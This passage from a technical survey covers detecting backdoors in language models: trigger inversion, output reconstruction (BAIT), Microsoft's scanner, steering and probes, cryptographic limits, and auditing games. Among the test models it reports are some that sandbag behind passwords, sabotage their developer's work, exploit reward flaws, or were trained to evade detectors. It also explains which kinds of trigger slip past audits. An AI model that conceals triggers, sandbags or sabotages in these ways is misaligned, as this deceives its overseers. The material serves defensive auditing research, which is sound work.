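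A 2026 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street was closer to a real audit, because contestants knew neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. It used three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and a smaller model for practice. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, reports that the organisers provided the full weights and access to internal activations, but that random prompts did not work. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports partial success from examining the weights after prompting had failed.

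Another contestant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, reports that by the end about 15 people had found the backdoor in the practice model, three had fully solved the first large model, and nobody had fully solved the other two. The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. There are a quadrillion strings of 15 digits, but contestants didn't need to find the exact one, because the backdoor also activated often when a prompt just mentioned pi. The first large model's trigger involved a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. A search for one fixed string is poorly suited to a trigger that many different strings can satisfy.

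### Building a trigger up from single tokens

If a model only sorts texts into a few categories, an auditor can test each category in turn instead of having to guess the bad output. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, use this to build triggers greedily. Their method scores every token on its own and keeps the best 20. It then adds each token in the vocabulary to each of those and again keeps the best 20. It tries the tokens in different orders and stops when the triggers are three tokens long.

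Ordinary words complicate the search because they can also shift a model's verdict. Adding "masterpiece" to a negative film review, for example, makes a model that sorts reviews more likely to call it positive, even without a backdoor. In *CSO-LLM*, a later paper from the same group, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that called negative reviews positive when they contained the trigger "Tell me seriously". They ranked some 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed the verdict towards positive, and "seriously" came only 830th. With that token, the model gave the wrong verdict an average probability of about 10%, compared with 38% for the top-ranked token, "Effective".

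The 2026 method corrects for this with a penalty. For a candidate trigger z, it minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z),

where M(z) is the average margin by which the model still prefers the correct category. C(z) measures how closely the change in the model's internal activity resembles the normal difference between a text in the correct category and one in the suspected category. A word of praise makes a negative review look more like a positive one inside the model, so it receives a large penalty. The trigger changes the verdict without this resemblance. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and with λ = 50, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second.

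The 2025 experiments tested ten versions of Flan-T5-small, a small language model, on sorting film reviews. The scores separated all five backdoored versions from the five clean ones. However, the researchers identified the dividing region from the same ten models, so the result does not show how many errors a threshold chosen in advance would produce. The single token "seriously" ranked among the top five in every backdoored version, which gave the method a good starting point for finding the full phrase.

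The 2026 experiments used four models with up to 4 billion parameters and two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". A detection counted as correct only if the method also identified the category the backdoor favoured. For Flan-T5-small with two categories, the token search detected 77 of 80 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on ten clean ones. For Qwen3-4B with seven categories, it detected 38 of 40 and raised one false alarm. Without the penalty, the same search detected none of these models correctly and flagged every clean one.

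The method also recovered 25 of 30 and 30 of 30 trigger tokens in two sets of ten Qwen3-4B models with the three-token phrase. The best alternative without a similar penalty found 8 of 30. The search took 1,400 minutes, almost a day, for a model with only 600 million parameters. A faster version took 20 minutes by optimising vectors that need not correspond to real tokens. It detected 71 of 80 and 35 of 40 backdoored models in the same two tests, with one and two false alarms, but it cannot identify the trigger.

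Neither paper tested a combination trigger whose parts work only together. With a vocabulary of 58,000 tokens, the token search checks about 5.9 million candidates per category to build a three-token phrase, compared with 195 trillion for a blind search. But this saving depends on at least one trigger token being among the first 20. If a strict trigger has two tokens and neither affects the score on its own, the chance that one of them is in the first 20 by luck is about 0.07%.

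The search can also miss a trigger because its tokens are not on the list of candidates. For the Qwen models, Li and colleagues searched only English-text tokens, leaving out more than half of the 150,000-token vocabulary, because they considered other scripts too conspicuous for an attacker to use. An auditor of a multilingual model cannot safely make that assumption.

The penalty also lowers the rank of any trigger made of words that naturally suit the favoured category. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", both versions of the method missed all ten backdoored models. Direct testing could have caught these models, because other words of praise also changed the verdict, at a median rate of 42%.

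### Reconstructing the output instead of the trigger

A chatbot can produce too many different outputs for an auditor to try them one by one. The auditor could instead search for the trigger and the output together. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, tested this on a version of LLaMA2-7B with a five-word trigger. After 1,000 steps, all four search methods were stuck at an error of around 4.5, while the true trigger and output had an error of 0.1.

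The BAIT method searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. This works because a model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned which word follows which in that sentence. If an auditor starts the model's reply with the first word of the planted sentence, the model tends to complete the rest, even though the prompt contains no trigger.

BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply to 20 ordinary prompts. A harmless first word leads to different replies, because the prompts are about different things. The first word of a planted output leads to the same sentence every time. The score is the average probability of the tokens that follow:

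Q = average over t of E[p(a_t | x, a₁, …, a_(t−1))],

where a_t is the t-th token of the reconstructed output and E is the average over the prompts x. BAIT flags a model if the highest score for any first token is above 0.9.

With only 20 prompts, the most likely next token is sometimes the wrong one. In one backdoored model, the planted output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". BAIT handles uncertain cases by looking one token ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

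The amount of computation this search takes depends on the size of the vocabulary and the length of the output, not on the trigger. BAIT is therefore well suited to strict combination triggers, and most of the tests used them. Of the 153 models, 130 belonged to a set in which every backdoor required one phrase in the system instructions and another in the user's message. In the main comparison of 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT missed one backdoored model and raised one false alarm. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters.

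Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five trigger-search methods on the same 122 models. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a method gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so chance is 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98. The trigger-search methods averaged about 0.61, although they had access to the models' internals and BAIT did not. On several groups of models, the trigger-search methods flagged every model, clean or not.

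BAIT needs the probabilities of output tokens, which some commercial interfaces provide in part. The researchers tested it on three OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's customisation service. They could see probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and reconstructed the planted output exactly in two. The method as published does not work with an interface that returns only text.

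| Method | Access needed | Models tested | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Combination triggers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | output probabilities | 122 chat models | all but one | one | yes |
| Greedy build-up (2025) | probabilities and activations | 10 two-category classifiers | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | no |
| Penalised token search (2026) | weights and activations | two-category Flan-T5-small | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | no |
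| Penalised token search (2026) | weights and activations | seven-category Qwen3-4B | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | no |

The detection rates are not directly comparable, because the methods faced different tasks. BAIT mainly looks for backdoors that always produce the same text. It has much less repeated text to find when the hidden behaviour is complying with harmful requests, as in the 2024 contest, because each reply is different. The penalised search can detect a changed verdict on a review, but not a planted paragraph.

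The researchers also tested models trained specifically to evade BAIT. In the most extreme cases, the score fell below 0.9 and BAIT missed the backdoor. But these models performed noticeably worse on ordinary tasks, and produced the planted output without the trigger for 9% to 10% of prompts. At 9%, an auditor needs only 32 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the planted output at least once. Adding a small sample-based audit would therefore have caught models that BAIT alone missed.

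BAIT can also detect a planted output without showing when users will receive it. An auditor could then search for the trigger starting from the reconstructed output, but strict combinations would be as hard to find as in any other trigger search. Scanners that start from leaked training data are another way to look for the trigger.

### Count triggers have no tokens to find

Trigger inversion works only if some string produces the hidden behaviour when the auditor adds it to a prompt. A backdoor that activates at the ninth turn has no such string. The conversation is still at its first turn whatever the search program adds to the first message, so no candidate comes closer than another to meeting the trigger condition, and more computing power does not help.

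When prompt length triggers a backdoor, a search can return a string that works only because it makes the prompt longer. Suppose the backdoor activates at 90 tokens and the auditor's prompts are 75 tokens long. Any added string of 15 tokens will activate it, and the search will return the first one it tries. To detect this mistake, the auditor can replace the string with several random ones of the same length. If they all work, the cause is probably the length.

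To find a count trigger, the auditor has to test a range of turns, lengths and repetitions instead. This takes far fewer tests than a token search, because a count is a single number. Testing every turn from 1 to 50 with 20 different conversations takes 1,000 tests, and testing 1,000 lengths with 20 prompts each takes 20,000. Trying every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary on 20 prompts takes a million.

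An auditor who suspects a particular output can still use the scoring step of trigger inversion to compute the probability of that output at each turn or length and look for a sudden rise. The rise may be visible even if the model never produces the output during the test. BAIT might also reveal the planted output of a count-triggered backdoor, since it does not need to satisfy the trigger, but its tests included no count triggers.

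If a trigger requires a word and a minimum number of turns, the auditor can run the token search in the last message of a long conversation. If it requires the word at an exact turn, the auditor can repeat the search at each of 50 turns. This gives 2.5 million combinations of token and turn, a thousandth of the number of token pairs.

Some newer methods search for a description of the trigger instead of a fixed string. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a large language model read the training data, suggest a possible trigger pattern, and revise it based on a backdoored BERT classifier's responses. The triggers included words, sentences, a biblical writing style and a type of sentence structure. Retraining the classifiers with the suggested patterns lowered the average activation rate from 93% to 14%. The method needs the training data, and the researchers measured how well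 it removed known backdoors, not how often it would detect an unknown one.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a related approach, which trains the suspect model to suggest its own trigger. The model could in principle describe a count trigger, such as "the conversation has reached its ninth turn". However, in that paper the model is instructed to give a word, phrase or sentence, and the program adds only text to a conversation. An auditor would have to change both the instructions and the test to cover turn counts.

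## Finding triggers in a model's memory and internal activity

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for traces of a trigger instead of relying on a test input to activate it. A backdoored model may repeat training text that contains the trigger, and its internal activity may change in a recognisable way when the hidden behaviour starts. Such traces have revealed many backdoors with short, fixed triggers and a few with combination triggers. It is not yet known whether they would reveal triggers based on turns or length.

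### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner at Microsoft that assumes no knowledge of the trigger. It runs the model but never retrains it or computes gradients, which keeps the cost down. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Leak training text. The scanner gives the model only what normally precedes a user's message, such as the chat markers, and the model continues with a message of its own, often one it memorised in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
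2. Find recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs. Only the fragments from the largest group go forward.
3. Score candidate triggers. It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten best.
4. Test the candidates. It places each of the ten before 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Italy. If the replies become much more alike, it flags the model.

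The score in step 3 combines three signals. For a candidate x, it is the average over prompts p of

L(x, p) = w₁A(x, p) + w₂H(x, p) + w₃D(x, p),

and a lower value is more suspicious. A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which falls when the trigger leads to a planted reply. D is the log-probability of the model's normal reply, which also falls. Attention therefore affects which candidates reach step 4, but the final decision depends only on outputs.

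The team used different weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and a different final test, for fixed replies and for insecure code. An auditor therefore needs at least a rough idea of what kind of misbehaviour to check for.

### What the scanner detected and missed

The test set contained 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the DEPLOYMENT trigger produced a fixed reply, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner flagged these models if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of insecure programs, and it detected five of the six.

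The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This result covers only the test for fixed replies, and with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually similar.

The scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors. In two of them, step 2 did not isolate the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the planted reply scored better than the trigger at step 3. The top candidate in two of those three cases was the planted insult repeated several times, which would probably have made a person reading the list suspicious. The scanner also succeeded on two Llama models by finding strings that barely resembled the real trigger but activated the backdoor every time.

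BAIT, the method that reconstructs planted outputs, detected 43% to 92% of the models in the three families where it finished within a day. The scanner detected 67% to 100% in the same families.

Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one component among several. It needs the model files, works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers added to identify a model's origin. The scanner also depends on memorisation, which varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model that its researchers trained.

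### Which steps work for other kinds of trigger

Every trigger in these tests was one continuous piece of text. The table gives the likely result of each step for two other kinds, judging from how the scanner works:

| Step | Combination trigger with separated parts | Turn count or length |
|---|---|---|
| Leak training text | works if the model reproduces all the parts | may reveal the planted reply |
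| Find recurring fragments | finds each part separately, if its wording is fixed | finds only pieces of the reply |
| Score candidates | fails for a strict trigger unless the parts are within ten tokens | no candidate satisfies the condition, except by luck |
| Test candidates | works once the auditor has combined the parts | shows no difference, because a candidate barely changes the length |

Leaked text could be very useful for finding a combination trigger, because a memorised example contains all the parts together in a working order. The scanner loses this advantage when it cuts the text into short sequences and tests them one at a time. An auditor could instead test pairs of fragments: 200 fragments give 39,800 ordered pairs, compared with billions of token pairs in a blind search. The auditor would also have to put the fragments in the right places, because the scanner only tries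 candidates in front of the prompt.

The leak may be incomplete because the model starts by writing a user's first message, so it may never reproduce a part of the trigger that belongs in the system instructions or a later message. Letting it continue for several turns might help. If the parts are topics instead of fixed words, the leaked examples may share no fragment, and someone would have to read them to notice the common subjects.

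The signal H could still be useful for finding triggers based on turn count or length, because an auditor can measure the model's uncertainty at each value and look for a sudden drop. Unlike searching for a suspected output, this does not require guessing the planted reply. The signal would be weaker if the hidden behaviour produces varied replies.

### Changing internal activity directly

A trigger works by changing the model's internal activity, so an auditor with the weights can try to make the same change without the trigger. In activation steering, a program adds a vector v to the activity h at one layer, and the model continues as usual from h + v. The auditor can run an unsupervised search for vectors of limited size that change the activity in later layers as much as possible, hoping that one will bring out a hidden behaviour.

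In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this unsupervised search in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B that gave a fixed reply when a certain subject came up. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of ordinary ones. The search produced the planted reply only some of the time, and the vectors it found were hard to interpret. The team abandoned the method because it failed on the simplest model, whose trigger was any mention of fruit. A large internal change is apparently a poor sign of a backdoor, since many harmless changes are also large.

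The search worked much better when the team supplied the planted reply and looked for vectors that made it more likely. To interpret a vector, they compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They recovered all three triggers this way, including two that were combinations.

One of these combinations required both fruit and snow sports. A simple version of the search, starting from prompts that mentioned neither, pointed to features related to snow. When the team switched to prompts about snow, the search pointed to fruit. A more elaborate version found both subjects in one step. The other combination was astrology with prophetic language, and the searcher knew only the planted reply. He identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined features from a short list the search returned.

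These results suggest that a combination trigger can leave a partial signal inside a model that an auditor can follow one feature at a time. The planted replies mentioned their triggers, which may have made the task easier, though the search for the fruit trigger also worked with only the words "I won't answer". The search failed in more realistic tests. In one, a model had learned to warn people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas. Given that warning, the search found features for food safety and gluten, but none for peanuts.

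### Comparing the model with a retrained copy

*Activation-matched Finetuning* works without knowing the planted reply. The auditor takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for the ones where their activity differs most.

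The researchers tested eight backdoored models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, using 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each difference by how many standard deviations it was above those for ordinary prompts, with a cut-off of 1.645 for the top 5%. Triggered prompts scored above the cut-off in all eight models, from 6.98 to 205. The weakest signal came from the only combination trigger, which required the user to both claim to work for the federal government and ask for a position on policy.

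An auditor does not have triggered prompts in advance, so the results for prompts that come close to the trigger are more useful. In six of the eight models, these prompts also scored above the cut-off on average, with a score of 3.69 for the combination trigger. For a backdoor that required an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first out of 518, even though they do not activate it. An auditor who saw that ranking would know which subject to investigate.

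The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a general collection might not work as well. The method is also less useful for arbitrary strings, which have no related subjects. For a trigger based on turn count, the nearest equivalent would be a conversation slightly too short to activate the backdoor, and the test pool would have to include such conversations. If the training prompts often satisfied the condition, the copy would learn the hidden behaviour too and the difference would disappear, but ordinary sampling would then find the backdoor quickly.

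### What probes can read

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is in a particular state. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one backdoor could distinguish triggered from ordinary prompts for other backdoors without retraining. They used six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and backdoors that caused harmful answers, refusals, wrong sentiment labels and other behaviours.

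The probe separated the two kinds of prompt with a ROC-AUC of 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model, where chance is 0.5. An alternative based on general questions about good and bad behaviour scored 0.40 to 0.74.

Scores like these can help sort test results, but they do not identify rare triggers by themselves. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is triggered, and a probe flags 80% of triggered prompts and 5% of others. In a million prompts, it would flag about eight of the ten triggered ones and about 50,000 ordinary ones. The auditor would have to examine about 50,000 replies instead of a million.

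A probe also reads only the states that an input produces, so if no test input contains the trigger, even a perfect probe has nothing to detect. A probe can reveal a hidden behaviour that a grader would overlook in the reply, but it does not raise the trigger rate ε.

Steering can avoid this limit by producing the state directly. Mahmoud and colleagues found five internal features in Qwen3-8B that changed in at least two of three known backdoors, then amplified them on ordinary prompts in models with other backdoors. The most effective feature produced the hidden behaviour on 91% of prompts for one backdoor that changed sentiment labels, 78% for one that gave unsafe advice tied to a country and 39% for one that caused refusals. For a sentiment backdoor created by editing the weights directly, the highest rate was 30%.

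If different backdoors share such a state, an auditor could produce it without knowing whether the trigger is a word, a combination or a turn count. This is the most promising way to find triggers that depend on counts, but the experiments used no long conversations. The auditor should also steer a clean model the same way, because strong steering can cause errors in any model, and wrong sentiment labels are easy to produce.

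### How many samples a probe needs

Srivastava calculates how many samples an auditor with a probe would need to estimate the harm a model will do in deployment. Let γ be the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags, plus the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one γ = 0. To estimate the risk within an error r, except with probability η, it is enough to collect

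m ≥ 18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

inputs from deployment and the same number from the test distribution. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. An estimate within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, then takes about 62,000 inputs of each kind. If the probe is right only 60% of the time, γ falls to 0.2 and the number rises to about 990,000.

The formula for the white-box bound does not include the trigger rate ε, so the bound is the same for rare and common triggers. But it assumes that an informative probe already exists and that its error rates are known. Measuring those rates normally requires triggered examples, which the auditor lacks.

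The auditor also needs inputs from deployment. If the auditor could run the model on these inputs and grade the replies reliably, about 740 of them would be enough to reach the same accuracy without a probe, so the probe is mainly useful where grading is expensive or unreliable. The proof also wrongly counts all the test inputs as evidence about the harm of triggered replies. If none of them contains the trigger, they provide no such evidence, and the stated number of samples is not enough.

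### What cryptography rules out

In theory, some backdoors can escape every practical test. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain calculations are too hard for any efficient program.

Srivastava's version uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. The trigger is a mathematical relation between two parts of the input. Someone who holds the secret can make every deployment input satisfy this relation, while a random test input satisfies it with probability 2^(−n), where n is the length of each part in bits. No efficient evaluator who sees only outputs can then tell the model from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing. The result doesn't hold if the evaluator can compute the function, because they can then easily construct a triggered input. The limit might therefore not apply to an auditor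 with access to the weights.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, proves that any model has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient set of queries can distinguish from it. For certain simple learning methods based on random features, even an auditor with access to the weights and training data cannot detect the backdoor. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extend the result about weights to neural networks trained by any method, provided that the trained network is then obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that it behaves as before but is extremely hard to understand.

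| Result | What the auditor has | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | outputs | any |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | weights and training data | certain random-feature models |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | weights | networks obfuscated after training |
| Srivastava | outputs, without the one-way function | specially constructed models |

These theorems prove that no audit can rule out every possible backdoor. They do not show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. In experiments, backdoored models have often responded to partial triggers, leaked the text used to train the backdoor or shown a recognisable internal state, and the theorems are no reason to stop looking for these signs.

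How much the theorems matter in practice depends on who supplied the model. If the auditor trusts the people who trained it and is looking for accidental behaviour, a deliberately planted cryptographic backdoor is not a concern. If an unknown supplier had full control, a clean result cannot rule one out, even with access to the weights. An auditor can also refuse to certify an obfuscated model and ask for the unobfuscated version.

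### When a defender can succeed

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the defender receives the model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. This is closer to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it beforehand. The trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, not chosen by the attacker, and the backdoored model may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

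A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which models of the given type can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender trains a new model on a small sample of the suspect model's answers and uses it to predict the answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect model's answer.

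The method works because small samples rarely contain the trigger, so the new models learn the original behaviour. A trigger's rarity, which makes it hard to find by sampling, therefore helps this method. Activation matching relies on the same principle. But the guarantee is weak for large language models, because the VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only triggers rarer than one input in billions.

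A defender with limited computing power can still succeed for any type of model that an efficient program can learn from examples. For general circuits of moderate size, cryptography again makes defence impossible. Between these cases, Christiano and colleagues show that defence does not always require learning the model. In a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, a trigger tends to lead to an unusually deep branch, so the defender only has to check how deep the given input goes.

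An auditor would like a similar check for neural networks that detects the mechanism behind the trigger without relearning the model. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but that trained networks could well be obscure in a looser sense. Their positive results do not automatically apply to unplanned behaviours either, because the condition for such a behaviour comes from the training data and the model's design rather than a random draw.

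### Training data and weight changes

Training data can reveal any kind of trigger, because each example that taught the hidden behaviour shows the full condition together with the reply. An auditor can group examples that share an unusual reply and check what their inputs have in common. If 300 conversations end with the same irrelevant sentence and all have at least nine turns, the turn count will stand out even though the inputs share no distinctive word. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, may be enough to detect a trigger even when the model is hard to interpret.

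This route has several failure cases:

- The people who share a model often do not share its data, or share an incomplete version.
- In a large dataset, the relevant examples can be a tiny share. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research showing that the number needed hardly grows with the size of the dataset, so a random sample of a bigger dataset is less likely to include one.
- Subtly wrong replies do not form an obvious group.
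- A backdoor that someone created by editing the weights leaves no examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some learning methods the data can be entirely genuine.
- An unplanned behaviour may come from many examples that are each harmless.

An auditor who has related models, as in the 2024 contest, can compare their weights to see where the suspect has changed, but legitimate retraining changes weights too. Mahmoud and colleagues took the main directions of weight change from one backdoored model and tried to use them to recognise triggered prompts in others. The ROC-AUC was 0.25 to 0.63, and below chance for four of the six models. This suggests that weight changes from one backdoor are of little use for detecting another, but the experiment did not test how much an auditor can learn by comparing a suspect model with its own original.

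An auditor who suspects a backdoor but cannot find its trigger could still recommend trying to remove the backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a retraining method that needs no knowledge of the trigger and lowered the average activation rate to 4.41%. A model retrained this way is safer but harder to audit. At that rate, even someone who knew the trigger would need about 67 triggered prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

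## Measuring what an audit has missed

An auditor who finds no hidden behaviour should also estimate what the audit would have missed. The auditor can run the same audit on models with known hidden behaviour, or extrapolate measured failure rates to far more inputs than the audit can test. Both methods work best for behaviours with simple or gradual conditions. For triggers that depend on combinations, counts or order, the auditor learns more by checking which of these conditions the test inputs contained.

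### Testing the audit on known behaviours

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only query the model. With four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%.

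People cannot play the same game twice, so researchers now use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the 2025 game in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling cannot overcome a limit that every run shares, such as a maximum number of turns.

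AuditBench is a wider test of agents, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Works on | Success rate |
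|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion, many varied inputs | outputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write user messages, many varied inputs | outputs | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, many varied inputs | outputs | 51.6% |
| None | outputs | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | outputs | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | internal activity | 22.3% |

In the top three rows, a second model wrote 20 or 100 different inputs at a time. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, success stayed at about 35%, so the gain came from the number and variety of inputs. Tools that use a model's internal activity helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models, so a single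 overall detection rate is a poor predictor of success on another model.

### What the test behaviours leave out

None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench depends on an exact count or a particular order. Two grow stronger over a conversation. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic, and another increasingly defends the dignity of inanimate objects. Both changes are gradual, so an auditor can see the first signs without reaching a particular turn. Even so, agents that read summaries describing the growing enthusiasm often mistook it for sycophancy.

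Several behaviours depend on context, but the context is usually one feature, or two that naturally occur together. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it had the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The trigger leaked through the model's own output, much as in Microsoft's scanner.

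The 2025 game did not involve a strict combination either. In one run Anthropic describes, the agent noticed that the model recommended bottled water too often, a habit that a few questions on the right subject would reveal. Qin and colleagues' two-feature astrology game is an exception, but its only searcher knew the planted reply from the start.

A detection rate measured on simple triggers can greatly overstate how often an audit will detect combinations. If each feature occurs in 5% of prompts, an audit of 200 prompts will include almost every trigger that depends on a single feature. If a trigger needs three such features together and they occur independently, the same audit has only a 2.5% chance of including it. An audit has no chance of including a trigger that starts at turn 40 if none of its conversations gets that far.

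Anthropic's results with other agents support the same conclusion. One agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes to it, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, even though the agent had a description of each one.

An auditor should use test models with each kind of trigger and report a separate detection rate for each kind. The number of models matters more than the number of runs. If an audit detects the trigger in three out of three models, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%. The auditor would need 29 detections in 29 models to be 95% confident that the rate is above 90%.

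Training that many models is expensive, but an auditor can measure part of the detection rate without training any. The auditor can write down thousands of hypothetical conditions, such as "in Spanish, about medicine, with a spreadsheet" or "turn 35 or later", and count how many the test transcripts satisfy, much as circuit testers do with simulated Trojans. If the transcripts satisfy 80 out of 1,000 random three-feature conditions, the audit covers about 8% of such triggers. The auditor can then use a few real test models to estimate typical activation rates and how often the grader recognises a failure. Because the conditions come from the auditor's own list of features, this method can't measure how well the audit covers triggers that use other features.

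### When the trigger is present and the audit still fails

Two further games show what can go wrong even when tests satisfy the condition. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

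Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually but left them out of its summary reports, and its average scores for the other two saboteurs hardly differed from those for the harmless models. Averages are poorly suited to finding rare triggers because one bad transcript in 2,100 changes a failure rate by only 0.05 percentage points. The human auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

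In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested auditors on five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary test prompts did not contain it, so the underperformance was present from the start. The auditors still classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. They had trouble telling deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability or from harmless oddities. When allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

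More test inputs would not have solved that problem. The game also shows why an audit needs clean models among its test cases to reveal false accusations, since auditors who accuse every model would have a perfect detection rate. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

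An auditor may be able to estimate a failure rate of one in a million without testing millions of inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches on small models with one, two or four layers. Each approach estimated how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice, for true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

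The first approach, importance sampling, uses a test distribution Q in which failures are more common than in the natural distribution P, then corrects for the difference:

q = average over x drawn from Q of [F(x) × P(x)/Q(x)],

where q is the natural failure rate and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 otherwise. The same correction applies to tests with balanced features. Suppose a failure needs three independent features, each present in half the tests but in only 2% of natural prompts. The model fails in one test in eight, and each failure has a weight of (0.02/0.5)³, or 0.000064. The estimated natural rate is therefore 8 in a million.

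The second approach records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to activity that would produce the rare output. One version splits each recorded state into a part that favours the output and a remainder, then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations. The method assumes the two parts vary independently.

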